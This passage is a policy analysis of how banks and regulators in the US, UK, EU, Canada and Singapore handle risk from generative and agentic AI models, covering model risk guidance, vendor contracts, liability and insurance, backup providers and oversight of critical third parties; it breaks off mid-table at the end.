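The best-known model risk standard is SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, traces the standard to the 2008 crisis, before which banks had relied on models that understated how severe losses could be when several things went wrong at once.

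SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. It also covered vendor models, and said banks should plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable, 15 years before Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5.

In 2021 the agencies asked whether they should clarify how their rules applied to AI, in the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) later urged the government to clarify how the guidance applied to banks that use AI and to their suppliers.

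On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) that excludes generative and agentic AI. The exclusion is in a footnote to the definition of a model, and the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats it in the main text. The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers credit scoring models, including those that use older kinds of machine learning, but not chat assistants or payment agents.

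The footnote matters less for chat than for generative models that produce a number, such as a score that ranks fraud alerts. The agencies define a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and a paragraph about mortgage charges is not an estimate. SR 11-7 also required quantitative estimates.

The rest of the guidance became softer too. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), SR 11-7 had no size threshold, whereas the agencies expect the new text to matter mostly to banks with more than $30bn in assets. The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank for not following it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. US banks have therefore lost a familiar but non-binding checklist for generative AI.

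### Replies to the exclusion

The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation. Even the critical article in American Banker concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects.

The article objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. AI agents often work in chains, with each agent's output feeding the next, so a mistake can pass through several agents before anyone notices it, and nobody clearly owns the result. The article ends by asking whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes without making a phone call.

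Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the pace of change does not relieve banks of their duty to face the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that existing tools are enough for examiners to check whether these systems operate safely. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want more and have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

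The agencies' reason is fair for conceptual soundness, since no bank could have validated the inner workings of a foundation model anyway. But it is a poor reason to leave out outcome tests, monitoring and limits on use, which can all be applied to a chat assistant, as the 1,000 mortgage questions show. In the guidance, the agencies also ask banks to consider models that share data, assumptions or methods and could therefore all go wrong at once. The example bank's six services on provider A fit that description better than almost any set of older models, but the footnote excludes them.

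### What followed in the autumn

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) bulletin list shows no such request up to 2 December. It does show a related request on 11 September, when the agencies asked for comments on new guidance about managing third parties. They extended the deadline in November.

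The closest thing to a replacement is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it gave its examiners on 4 November. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for what regulators used to call AI, following an executive order. The framework's 16 components include model risk, suppliers, testing and resilience. The OCC (2026) states that it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

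The OCC tells examiners to look first at what could happen if a system fails, not at how advanced it is. A simple rule-based program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, some older model risk principles may still be useful, but a bank can adapt how often and how independently it checks a model to account for changing answers, frequent updates and reliance on outside providers. Those are most of the reasons ordinary validation breaks down, so the OCC has at least identified the problem.

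The framework sets no enforceable requirements, so it does not oblige banks to work out how to validate models they did not build. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not decide separately how much AI risk it will accept. Risk from AI belongs within existing categories such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This removes a natural place to attach a capital charge for AI, but it also avoids counting one loss under two categories.

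### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators have drawn the boundary more widely:

| | Main document | Firms covered | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30bn in assets | Left out, though OCC examiners have their own framework |
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in force since May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | No exclusion, and a model's output need not be a number |
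| Canada | Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, in force from May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | The definition of a model includes AI |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk, proposed in November 2025 | All financial institutions | Included, along with AI agents |

A chat assistant turns input into output by a mathematical method, and the British definition allows the output to be words, so a UK bank has good reason to put the assistant on its list of models. A US bank can leave the same assistant off. Canada's definition names AI, which leads to a result similar to Britain's. Singapore's regulator chose to write guidelines for AI itself instead of extending its guidelines for models.

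A wider scope does not let anyone inspect the model's internals. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been validated as strictly as their own. A bank can hardly do that for a foundation model, and most UK firms already rely on their vendors' assurances for third-party AI. A UK bank that takes the expectation literally would have to stop using these models or accept the provider's word. Most will probably test their own use of the model and record what they cannot validate as a limitation, which is roughly what a careful US bank would do without being asked.

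None of the four regimes sets a capital requirement for model risk.

### What US examiners ask

US examiners did not wait for a rulebook. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in every routine examination, as Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports from a Reuters article based on three unnamed sources. The questions, which come in writing and in person, go beyond shutdown switches and subcontractors' security. Examiners also ask about:

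- the technical limits on what a system may do, and how people review its work
- which employees have the power to step in when a system fails
- documented backup plans, and a way to disentangle the bank from a vendor whose system has been compromised
- whether the tool can reach data, or draw conclusions from data, that the bank never authorised it to use

The last question is specific to this kind of AI. A customer service tool that can search all the bank's documents might infer from a payment to a clinic that a customer is ill, and reveal this to an employee who had no need to know. Ordinary access controls would not stop this if the tool was allowed to see the payment.

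The agencies called the exercise fact-finding and did not demand particular practices. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said in May that banks were relying on existing frameworks and that regulators should assess whether their guidance "is fit for the future".

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, went further in September. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A small bank can now read the questions in advance, which helps a great deal if it has no model validators of its own.

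How much examiners can do with the answers is in dispute. Federal regulators recently raised the threshold for formally criticising a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap those policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks. Under the higher threshold, an examiner who learns that a bank has never tested its chat assistant may find it harder to insist on testing.

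### When a wrong model changes capital

Many large banks use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets for loans. Errors in these models affect required capital, unlike errors in other models. Suppose validators find that the example bank's mortgage model predicts too few defaults, and correcting it raises risk-weighted assets from €20bn to €22bn (illustrative figures again). At 8%, the bank needs €160m more capital. EU rules also require banks to add a margin for errors they cannot rule out, so a bank needs more capital for a poorly understood model than for a well understood one.

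Nothing similar happens when the chat assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong. If the bank does nothing about the errors, they affect its capital requirement only through losses that customers claim, unless a supervisor decides to impose an add-on for weak controls.

This is probably the right result for the chat assistant. If a tenth of its 2,000 wrong answers a month each led to €60 in compensation, the bank would pay €12,000 a month, and no sensible capital charge on that amount would pay for a team of testers. The case is less clear for the payment agent, because the bank cannot show by testing that large errors are rare. Its protection depends on a payment cap and on whether the person approving the largest payments still reads them.

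## Contracts, liability, backup models and exit plans

Tests and payment limits make harmful errors rarer, but some will still get through, and a provider can withdraw its model. Contracts and insurance then determine who pays for the losses, and the bank needs a backup to keep serving customers. The example bank could recover only a small part of a large loss, so it depends mostly on the backup.

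### What to settle before signing

The example bank reaches provider A through six software vendors and has no direct contract with provider A. It has to ask each vendor for the terms it needs, and the vendor may have to get some of them from provider A.

| Subject | What the bank should ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | A fixed version, and notice before it changes | An update can spoil answers that the bank has already tested |
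| Retirement | Notice at least as long as the bank needs to move the service | Mortgage document checks take six months to move |
| Service levels | Targets for uptime, speed and correct answers | A model can run all month and be wrong |
| Information and audit | Test results, outside audit reports, a right to inspect | The bank cannot examine the model itself |
| Incidents | A report within hours, with the cause and the model version | Without it, the bank's teams may not see that their losses share a cause |
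| Subcontractors | The names of the model provider and the cloud, and a say before they change | The bank's map of suppliers goes out of date |
| Data | No training on the bank's data, an agreed location, deletion at the end | Customer letters contain account details |
| Liability | A cap that bears some relation to the possible loss | A year's fees may be tiny by comparison |
| Termination | Return of data, and continued service while the bank moves | A bank that cannot leave has little leverage |

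The bank can use its own map to work out how much notice it needs. If a vendor promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the bank has just enough time to move customer chat, which takes two months. Moving the mortgage checks takes 26 weeks, so they would stop for about 17 weeks.

An uptime target of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month and does not limit wrong answers. A vendor is more likely to accept an accuracy target if the bank supplies the test questions and correct answers, because the vendor can then run the test before it releases an update.

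Contracts cannot guarantee access to a model in every situation. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, no notice period in a customer's contract could have kept the model available to them.

### What US and EU rules ask of a contract

In the United States, the main text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023), which has 17 headings on contracts. Under "Subcontracting", the agencies suggest that a bank consider whether the supplier must tell it before using a subcontractor, and whether the bank can leave without penalty if the subcontracting breaches the contract. They also suggest considering whether the supplier must keep working during a dispute. None of this is compulsory, and much of it uses phrases such as "may want to consider".

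Article 30 of DORA, which is binding law, requires every contract for ICT services to cover subcontracting, the location of data, service levels, notice periods and the return of the bank's data if the supplier fails. The supplier must also help with incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance. For critical or important functions, the contract must add measurable performance targets, notice of anything that could materially affect the service, contingency plans that the supplier tests, and rights to inspect and audit. It must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves away. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as ICT under DORA, so these rules apply to it.

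DORA specifies what a contract must cover but lets the parties set most of the numbers. A contract with sixty days' notice could formally comply and still leave the example bank without mortgage checks for four months. Neither DORA nor the US guidance sets a minimum that a supplier must pay when it fails.

The US guidance may soon become much shorter. On 11 September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement that omits the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and drops the concept of "critical activities" (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks, and a supplier inventory would become something that "may be useful". The agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment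 Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), so the 2023 guidance still stands.

Bank associations had asked the agencies to keep this detail, although banks often ask for less detailed rules. In May, the Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups (2026) published *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies*, based on a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, PNC and Anthropic. Banks there said they can point to the guidance to justify a request for information when an AI company or another large supplier resists it, and they worried about losing that leverage. One participant cited the exclusion of generative AI from the model risk guidance as an example of a harmful change.

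The trade groups also asked that examiners not criticise a bank for failing to get information that no supplier will provide. This is fair to a bank with no alternative, but it also removes one of the few reasons a bank has to turn down a vendor that discloses nothing. The September proposal gives banks more of this leniency but removes the detail they use in negotiations, which probably leaves them worse off with AI suppliers.

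### Who pays for a €500m loss

Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose, for illustration, that the example bank pays each of its six vendors €3m a year, that each vendor pays €1m of this to provider A, and that all the contracts have such a cap. Provider A then fails for ten working days and the bank loses €500m, as in its severe scenario. The bank has €50m of insurance.

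| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The six vendors, at most | €18m | 4% |
| Insurers, if the policy pays in full | €50m | 10% |
| The bank | €432m | 86% |

The €18m is the most the bank could recover. Contracts often exclude indirect losses, which might include the €150m of fraud. The vendors would be unlikely to pay the €200m in fines, because regulators would impose those for the bank's own failure to prepare a backup. The remaining €150m, for manual work and compensation, is still eight times the cap. Refunds for missed uptime targets would add little, since the bank pays all six vendors a total of €1.5m a month. The bank can deduct recoveries from its recorded loss only once it receives the money.

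The vendors have good reason to refuse a higher cap. If twenty banks use the same vendor and provider A fails, the vendor owes them up to €60m under the current cap, everything it earned from them that year, and can recover at most €20m from provider A. Without the cap, the banks could end up with large claims on a bankrupt company, and they would have to replace its software as well as the model.

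A direct contract with a model provider might not protect a bank much. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise in their terms to cover certain claims over their models' output, mainly intellectual property claims. It calls these promises narrow, because no provider will accept open-ended liability for everything its customers build. If a publisher sued the bank because the model had copied its text, the provider might cover the claim. If the model misled borrowers about a repayment charge, the bank would probably have to cover their claims itself. Large banks negotiate private terms, so some may have better protection than the public documents suggest.

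Because compensation from suppliers will cover so little of its losses, a bank with limited bargaining power should probably push for notice, incident reports and a transition period before it argues about the liability cap.

### What insurers cover, exclude and leave unclear

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 1,430 combinations, they could identify a position in 461:

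- Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these.
- They excluded it in 20%.
- In the other 28% the answer was unclear, usually because the policy was written for something else and does not mention AI.

The researchers read marketing material and public filings, not signed policies, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit. For events at a bank, the position looks roughly like this:

| Event | Insurance |
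|---|---|
| An assistant gives customers false information | Several dedicated AI policies claim to cover it |
| A model slowly becomes less accurate | Munich Re backs performance guarantees that a vendor gives its customers |
| A hidden instruction makes a model leak data | Some AI policies claim to cover leaks; under an ordinary cyber policy, it may depend on whether the trick counts as unauthorised access |
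| A criminal imitates an executive on video to obtain a payment | One insurer covers the cost of responding; cover for the stolen money depends on the crime policy |
| Staff use an AI tool the bank has not approved | No product claims to cover it, and several exclude it |
| One provider's failure hits many customers at once | No public product covers the combined loss |

Dedicated AI insurance policies have small limits for a large bank. The study gives $25m for one policy and $50m for another. Older kinds of policy are also starting to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader one that the researchers match to 39 of their 55 threats.

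The coverage insurers offer does not match the AI incidents reported so far. A companion study by the same group counted 3,054 public AI incidents between 2024 and 2026. Insurers say seven products cover a model's gradual decline, which accounted for none of these incidents. They say three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent type of incident. The comparison is a little unfair, since gradual decline seldom makes the news.

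### Why a shared provider is hard to insure

Insurance works when most customers have no claim in a given year, so their premiums pay for the few who do. Suppose twenty banks each buy €50m of cover against the failure of their AI provider, and each provider fails on average once in 50 years (illustrative figures). The insurer would pay an average of €1m a year per bank, whether or not the banks share a provider.

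The amount the insurer must set aside depends on whether the banks share a provider. If the twenty banks use separate providers, more than three would claim in the same year only about once in 1,700 years, so €150m would be ample. If all twenty use provider A, one failure brings twenty claims, and the insurer needs €1bn. If setting money aside costs 7% a year, as it does for the example bank, the break-even premium is about €1.5m per bank with separate providers and €4.5m with a shared one.

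The example bank could instead hold €50m more of its own capital. That would cost €3.5m a year, plus an average loss of €1m, for a total of €4.5m again. When every customer depends on the same provider, the insurer must hold as much money per bank as each bank would have held itself, so the insurance saves nothing. A large insurer could do a bit better by using the same €1bn to back unrelated risks such as storms, but it would still want to limit its exposure to the shared provider.

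Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by checking AI threats against six classical conditions for insurability. Losses from a shared model are not independent, they have no clear upper limit, and few customers would pay a premium that reflected both problems. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot readily price a mistake by one provider that affects many customers.

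The researchers compare six arrangements that might fill the gap and expect them to develop in this order: promises by the providers, customers adding a second provider, mutual pools owned by their members, reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. Each has a weakness. For example, twenty banks that all use provider A could pool their small losses, but they would need outside money if they all claimed at once. A catastrophe bond pays out investors' money when a defined event occurs, but nobody has agreed on a measure of AI failure that would track customers' actual losses. In the near term, the researchers expect insurers to cap or exclude losses from provider failures, so a bank should check its policy for such a clause before counting on the €50m.

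### Preparing a backup

Shelby sorts AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is "substitutable" if the bank can move to another model within acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if it can fall back on staff or simple rules, and "irreducible" if it can do neither. The choice of backup for each service should follow from this and from the service's impact tolerance. For the example bank's six services on provider A, a plan might look like this, with illustrative figures:

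| Service | Longest tolerable stop | Backup | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | 1 day | Provider C | €7m |
| Repair of failed payments | 1 day | Staff who already repair a tenth by hand, plus trained colleagues | €4m |
| Fraud alert summaries | 2 days | Trained staff from other teams | €1m |
| Money-laundering case reports | 5 days | Provider C | €3m |
| Mortgage document checks | 10 days | An open-weight model that the bank runs itself | €5m |
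| Phone call notes | 10 days | Call staff write their own | None |
| Total | | | €20m |

The earlier surcharge calculation assumed a cost of €20m. A bank that used idle staff to protect everything would pay much more. Keeping 200 people on standby for chat alone, at €1,500 a week each, would cost €15.6m a year.

**A second provider** takes the most preparation. The bank and its vendor would:

1. approve provider C in advance;
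2. rewrite the prompts for C's model and run the bank's 1,000 test questions on it;
3. reserve enough capacity with C for full traffic;
4. send C about 5% of real conversations every day, so that faults show up before an emergency;
5. switch all traffic to C for a few hours every quarter and measure how long the change takes.

The bank buys its chat service from a vendor, so the vendor has to agree to these arrangements. The contract should require the vendor to support a second model.

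**A model the bank runs itself** would keep working if a provider went bankrupt or received a government order to shut off its models. The bank can train it further on the mortgage examples it used for provider A's model, if it kept them. But the bank has to pay for servers that sit mostly idle and for engineers who can run them, and the answers may be worse.

**Manual work** needs no second supplier, but it needs people who still know how to do the job. Shelby argues that a fallback is not a control if it exists on paper but has no resources. In one of his examples, a staffed call centre backs up an assistant that answers customers' first questions. That fallback fails if the firm cuts the call centre too far. In the other, a firm replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and shuts the old rules down, which creates an irreducible dependency in a critical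 service, perhaps without anybody deciding to. The examples are invented and his classifications are judgements without a numerical scale, but a bank can quickly check for both mistakes.

### How backups fail

The commonest trap for the example bank is the shared cloud. Provider B shares cloud 1 with provider A, so provider C on cloud 2 looks like the safer backup:

| Backup for provider A | Provider A withdraws its models | Cloud 1 fails | A government order hits several US providers |
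|---|---|---|---|
| Provider B on cloud 1 | Works | Fails | May fail |
| Provider C on cloud 2 | Works | Depends on the vendor | May fail |
| The bank's own model on its own machines | Works | Works, if the software around it does too | Works |
| Staff | Works | Works, if they can reach their systems | Works |

The vendor matters because its software has to send the questions to provider C. If that software runs on cloud 1, an outage there stops the chat even though C's model still works. The bank would find this out only by switching off both provider A and cloud 1 in a test.

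Prompts are another weak point, since one tuned for the main model may produce the wrong format on the backup. A backup that once worked may also fail later, because the provider has retired the model or the bank has spent a year improving only its main model's prompts. Sending the backup some real work each day catches both problems early.

Firms sometimes don't switch to a ready backup because the main model still answers on time, even though more of its answers are wrong. Shelby calls this silent degradation. An impact tolerance that counts only hours of downtime does not capture it, so he proposes that firms also set a tolerance for correctness and decide beforehand how bad a model must get to count as failed.

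For the mortgage chat, the bank could switch to provider C whenever the assistant gets 35 or more of the nightly 1,000 test questions wrong, compared with the usual 20 or so. Chance alone would trigger a switch no more than about once every two years. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the first test would catch it about 99% of the time. By then, customers would have received roughly 170 wrong answers over one day. Shelby concedes that monitoring is considerably harder when a firm uses a model through an outside service whose version may change without notice.

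### Leaving for good

An exit plan covers the permanent loss of provider A or a vendor. The interagency guidance suggests working out the alternatives, the time and staff each would need, the cost of leaving, and what happens to data and jointly owned work. DORA requires an exit strategy for ICT services that support critical or important functions.

For AI, the exit plan should also list what the bank must keep on its own systems: the prompts, the test questions with their correct answers, the examples used for further training, and a log of each agent's actions. Even if the vendor returns all of the bank's documents, the bank may still be unable to rebuild the mortgage checks, because the extra training stays inside provider A's model.

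The plan also needs triggers and a named person who can act on them. A missed payment by the provider, a new legal restriction or a second serious incident in a year might each start the move. Without agreed triggers, a bank tends to wait. In their May report, the trade groups make the same point about supervision, arguing that a bank with live monitoring, tested "circuit breakers" and a repair plan manages its risk better than one with extensive documentation that doesn't know what to do when something breaks. The groups have an interest in lighter paperwork, but on this evidence they are right.

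### Banks with no bargaining power

Small banks usually sign the contract the vendor sends them. Many depend on a core provider, a company that runs their accounts and payments and increasingly supplies their AI tools too. In a request for information, the OCC (2025) acknowledged that mergers among core providers and other essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can reduce community banks' negotiating power. In its *Response to OCC RFI on Community Banks' Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2026), the community banks' association ICBA asked for better access to information and technology products that work together more easily.

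Banks may soon be able to share some of the work of checking suppliers. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) reports that the FDIC is working with trade groups on a standards body that would certify whether suppliers meet federal expectations. Under the plan in *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), an assessor would examine a supplier once and update the result over time, and many banks could reuse it. If a review costs €50,000, a hundred banks reviewing the same supplier separately would spend €5m. Suppliers could choose whether to take part, though, and each bank would remain responsible for its own contract, monitoring and oversight. Certification would also give a small bank little indication of whether it could manage without the supplier.

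A small bank can do much to protect itself without anyone's consent. It can sign for one year instead of five, choose a vendor that already offers more than one model, and keep copies of its own data. It can limit AI to tasks its staff could take back the next morning. It can also record what the vendor refused to disclose, as the 2023 guidance recommends, and use that guidance as a free checklist even after the agencies rescind it.

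Revell (2026), in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*, argues that a community bank can get past the limits of its core provider by buying a licence directly from an AI company. This could improve the bank's position, because it would know which model it uses and have a contract with the maker. But the bank would then have a second large supplier in addition to its core provider, and a bank with 40 employees would have to manage both.

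## Supervising the shared providers directly

A bank with 40 employees cannot make an AI company test its data centres or announce its updates, and the much larger example bank does not even have a contract with provider A. But financial authorities in the UK and the EU can oversee a supplier directly once they have designated it a critical third party, and US regulators have an older power to examine companies that do work for banks. Cloud companies have been the main target of the British and European powers so far. No authority appears to have designated a company for its AI models.

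### How the warnings moved from cloud to AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, began monitoring reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and on cloud companies in 2018. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) quotes the FPC's 2021 conclusion that growing reliance on a few suppliers for vital services could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those services more directly. The FPC's argument rested on market concentration, because one supplier's failure would affect many firms at once.

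The US Treasury made a similar point about cloud computing in 2023 and added that regulators lacked good data on how concentrated the sector's use of it was.

Warnings about AI followed in 2024. In May an article in the ECB's Financial Stability Review argued that if a few companies came to supply most AI, operational risk would grow and some suppliers might become too big to fail. In October an International Monetary Fund report on AI in capital markets, which drew on interviews with market participants, recommended that financial firms map how their data, models and computing depend on one another. In November the Financial Stability Board listed dependence on outside suppliers among the main ways AI could endanger finance, because so few companies make the specialised chips, run the clouds and train the largest models.

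All three mostly described what would happen if banks came to depend on AI companies. The best evidence on whether banks already did came from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the same month. Three companies made up 44% of the model providers that firms named. By that measure models were concentrated, but much less than cloud services, where the figure was 73%.

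In April 2025 the FPC named operational risk from AI service providers as one of its four concerns about AI, alongside AI in banks' core decisions, AI in financial markets and new cyber threats. A year later it judged that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* by Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. But the FPC expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

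In July the Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, both published reports on the risks that AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

### The Treasury Committee loses patience

The sharpest criticism came from the British MPs on the Treasury Committee, who thought the warnings had gone on long enough. In a September 2025 letter, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the committee asked large AI and cloud companies how each had prepared for outages and what designation would mean for it.

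Officials told the MPs in October that they already had most of the tools they needed. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale of the FCA said that firms already relied on third parties for significant matters, and that AI could increase the risk from this reliance but was not a new kind of risk. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England said that firms rated roughly 70% of their AI uses as low-impact, but that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the models they were using.

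The Committee's report in January 2026 accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and that the Bank and the FCA run stress tests specific to AI. Its evidence of delay was strong, because the Treasury had had the legal power to designate companies for over a year and had designated none.

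*Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the charge, arguing that existing rules already apply to AI. Breeden listed the Bank's work, including a group with industry that studies concentration among model providers, simulations of whether AI trading agents would all move the same way, and work to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. The letter doesn't mention a test in which a large model provider disappears. Meg Hillier, the Committee's chair, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

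### The British test and its first four companies

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the Treasury may designate a company only if it thinks that failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The regulators usually recommend a company first. The company then has about three months to respond, and the Treasury takes about three more to decide.

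The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, eighteen months after the rules came into force. They cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversee them jointly.

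The providers have two sets of duties. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) lists six Fundamental Rules on conduct, including acting prudently, controlling the company's affairs responsibly and dealing openly with regulators. More detailed rules cover governance, supply chains, cyber resilience, changes to systems, and the handling and reporting of incidents.

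Regulators can demand information from a company, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. If it does not comply, they can publicly censure it, put conditions on its services or stop it from serving regulated firms. The last power is hard to use, because barring a cloud company on which hundreds of banks run their systems would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. Public censure is a more credible threat, particularly for a company that sells reliability.

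Designation is also narrow in scope. The FCA says it differs from authorisation and covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told the Treasury Committee that it implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of those services, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

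Whether a company like provider A would pass the test depends on what its customers do with its models. Suppose twenty large UK banks all use them. If the banks use the models to write up phone calls, the provider's failure would only inconvenience their staff, but if they use them to repair failed payments and check new accounts, it could stop millions of people from paying or being paid. The provider's contracts and market share might be the same in both cases, so the Treasury needs to know how the banks use the models.

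From 18 March 2027, firms must send the regulators a yearly register of their important third-party arrangements. The FCA expects these registers to help it find candidates for designation. If regulators recommended a company on the day the first registers arrived, and the decision took the usual six months, it would come in mid-September 2027. The Treasury could act sooner, because the law lets it designate a company without a recommendation.

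### The EU's nineteen

The EU moved first. In November 2025 it designated 19 technology companies, including the three big cloud providers, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services (Muvija M and Young, 2026, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*). None of the 19 mainly makes AI models.

Under DORA, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets jointly choose which technology providers to supervise directly. They consider how a large failure at the provider would affect financial stability, how important its customers are, how far those customers use it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They must also count indirect reliance through subcontractors. This suits model providers well, because one that serves banks only through software vendors could still qualify, provided that the banks have recorded it in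 their registers.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a provider refuses to cooperate with an information request or an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. The authority cannot force the provider to follow a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't, and the authority can make a refusal public.

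As a last resort, a national supervisor can order a bank to suspend or end its use of the provider. For the example bank, an order to drop provider A would have the same effect as provider A withdrawing, except that the supervisor could allow time for the move. With 26 weeks' notice, the bank could move all six services in an orderly way.

The British and European regimes overlap heavily, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft fall under both. In January 2026 the authorities signed an agreement to share information and coordinate their oversight.

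### What US regulators can do

The United States has no list of critical third parties. Its regulators rely on the Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 law passed when banks had begun to outsource their bookkeeping. When a bank outsources services that the Act covers, the bank's regulator can examine the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must also notify the regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

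The Act covers jobs such as posting deposits and preparing statements, along with "similar functions". Regulators have long read this broadly enough to examine the large companies that run small banks' accounts. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. An AI model that drafts letters to customers or reconciles payments would seem to fit as well, though nobody has publicly tested this.

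Regulators can use the American power sooner than those in the European regimes because they don't have to designate a provider first. But it applies to services that a company performs for banks, and it doesn't make any agency responsible for deciding which suppliers matter to the whole system. It is also unclear how far the power extends to fourth parties. Provider A works for the example bank's software vendors, so a lawyer could argue that the bank never had it perform any services.

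A separate rule, in force since 2022, requires providers of these services to warn their bank customers when a security incident disrupts or degrades a service for four hours or more, which would cover most long outages.

Pressure to do more comes from Congress and parts of the financial industry. Warner (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Treasury Secretary in June what the department was doing to give banks timely guidance on overseeing AI from outside vendors. The same month, ICI (2026), which represents fund managers, wrote that new technologies may create dependence on a limited number of providers and let weaknesses spread between institutions. It called for structured collaboration between regulators, technology companies and financial firms.

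### Does overseeing a cloud company cover the models it sells?

The big cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so some of the AI that banks use already comes from companies that regulators oversee directly. It is less clear how much of that AI the regulators will examine.

The UK Treasury designates a whole legal entity, but it tells the company privately which services it considers material, and the regulators concentrate on those. They review the list periodically and can change it. If Microsoft's list, for example, includes access to models, the regulators can ask how Microsoft keeps that access running and manages the suppliers behind it. If the list includes only storage and computing, they would still cover the machines that run the models, but might never discuss the models.

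The bank's route to the model therefore makes a large difference:

| How the bank gets the model | Who is under direct UK oversight |
|---|---|
| From the model company itself | Nobody, unless it runs on a designated cloud, and then only the cloud |
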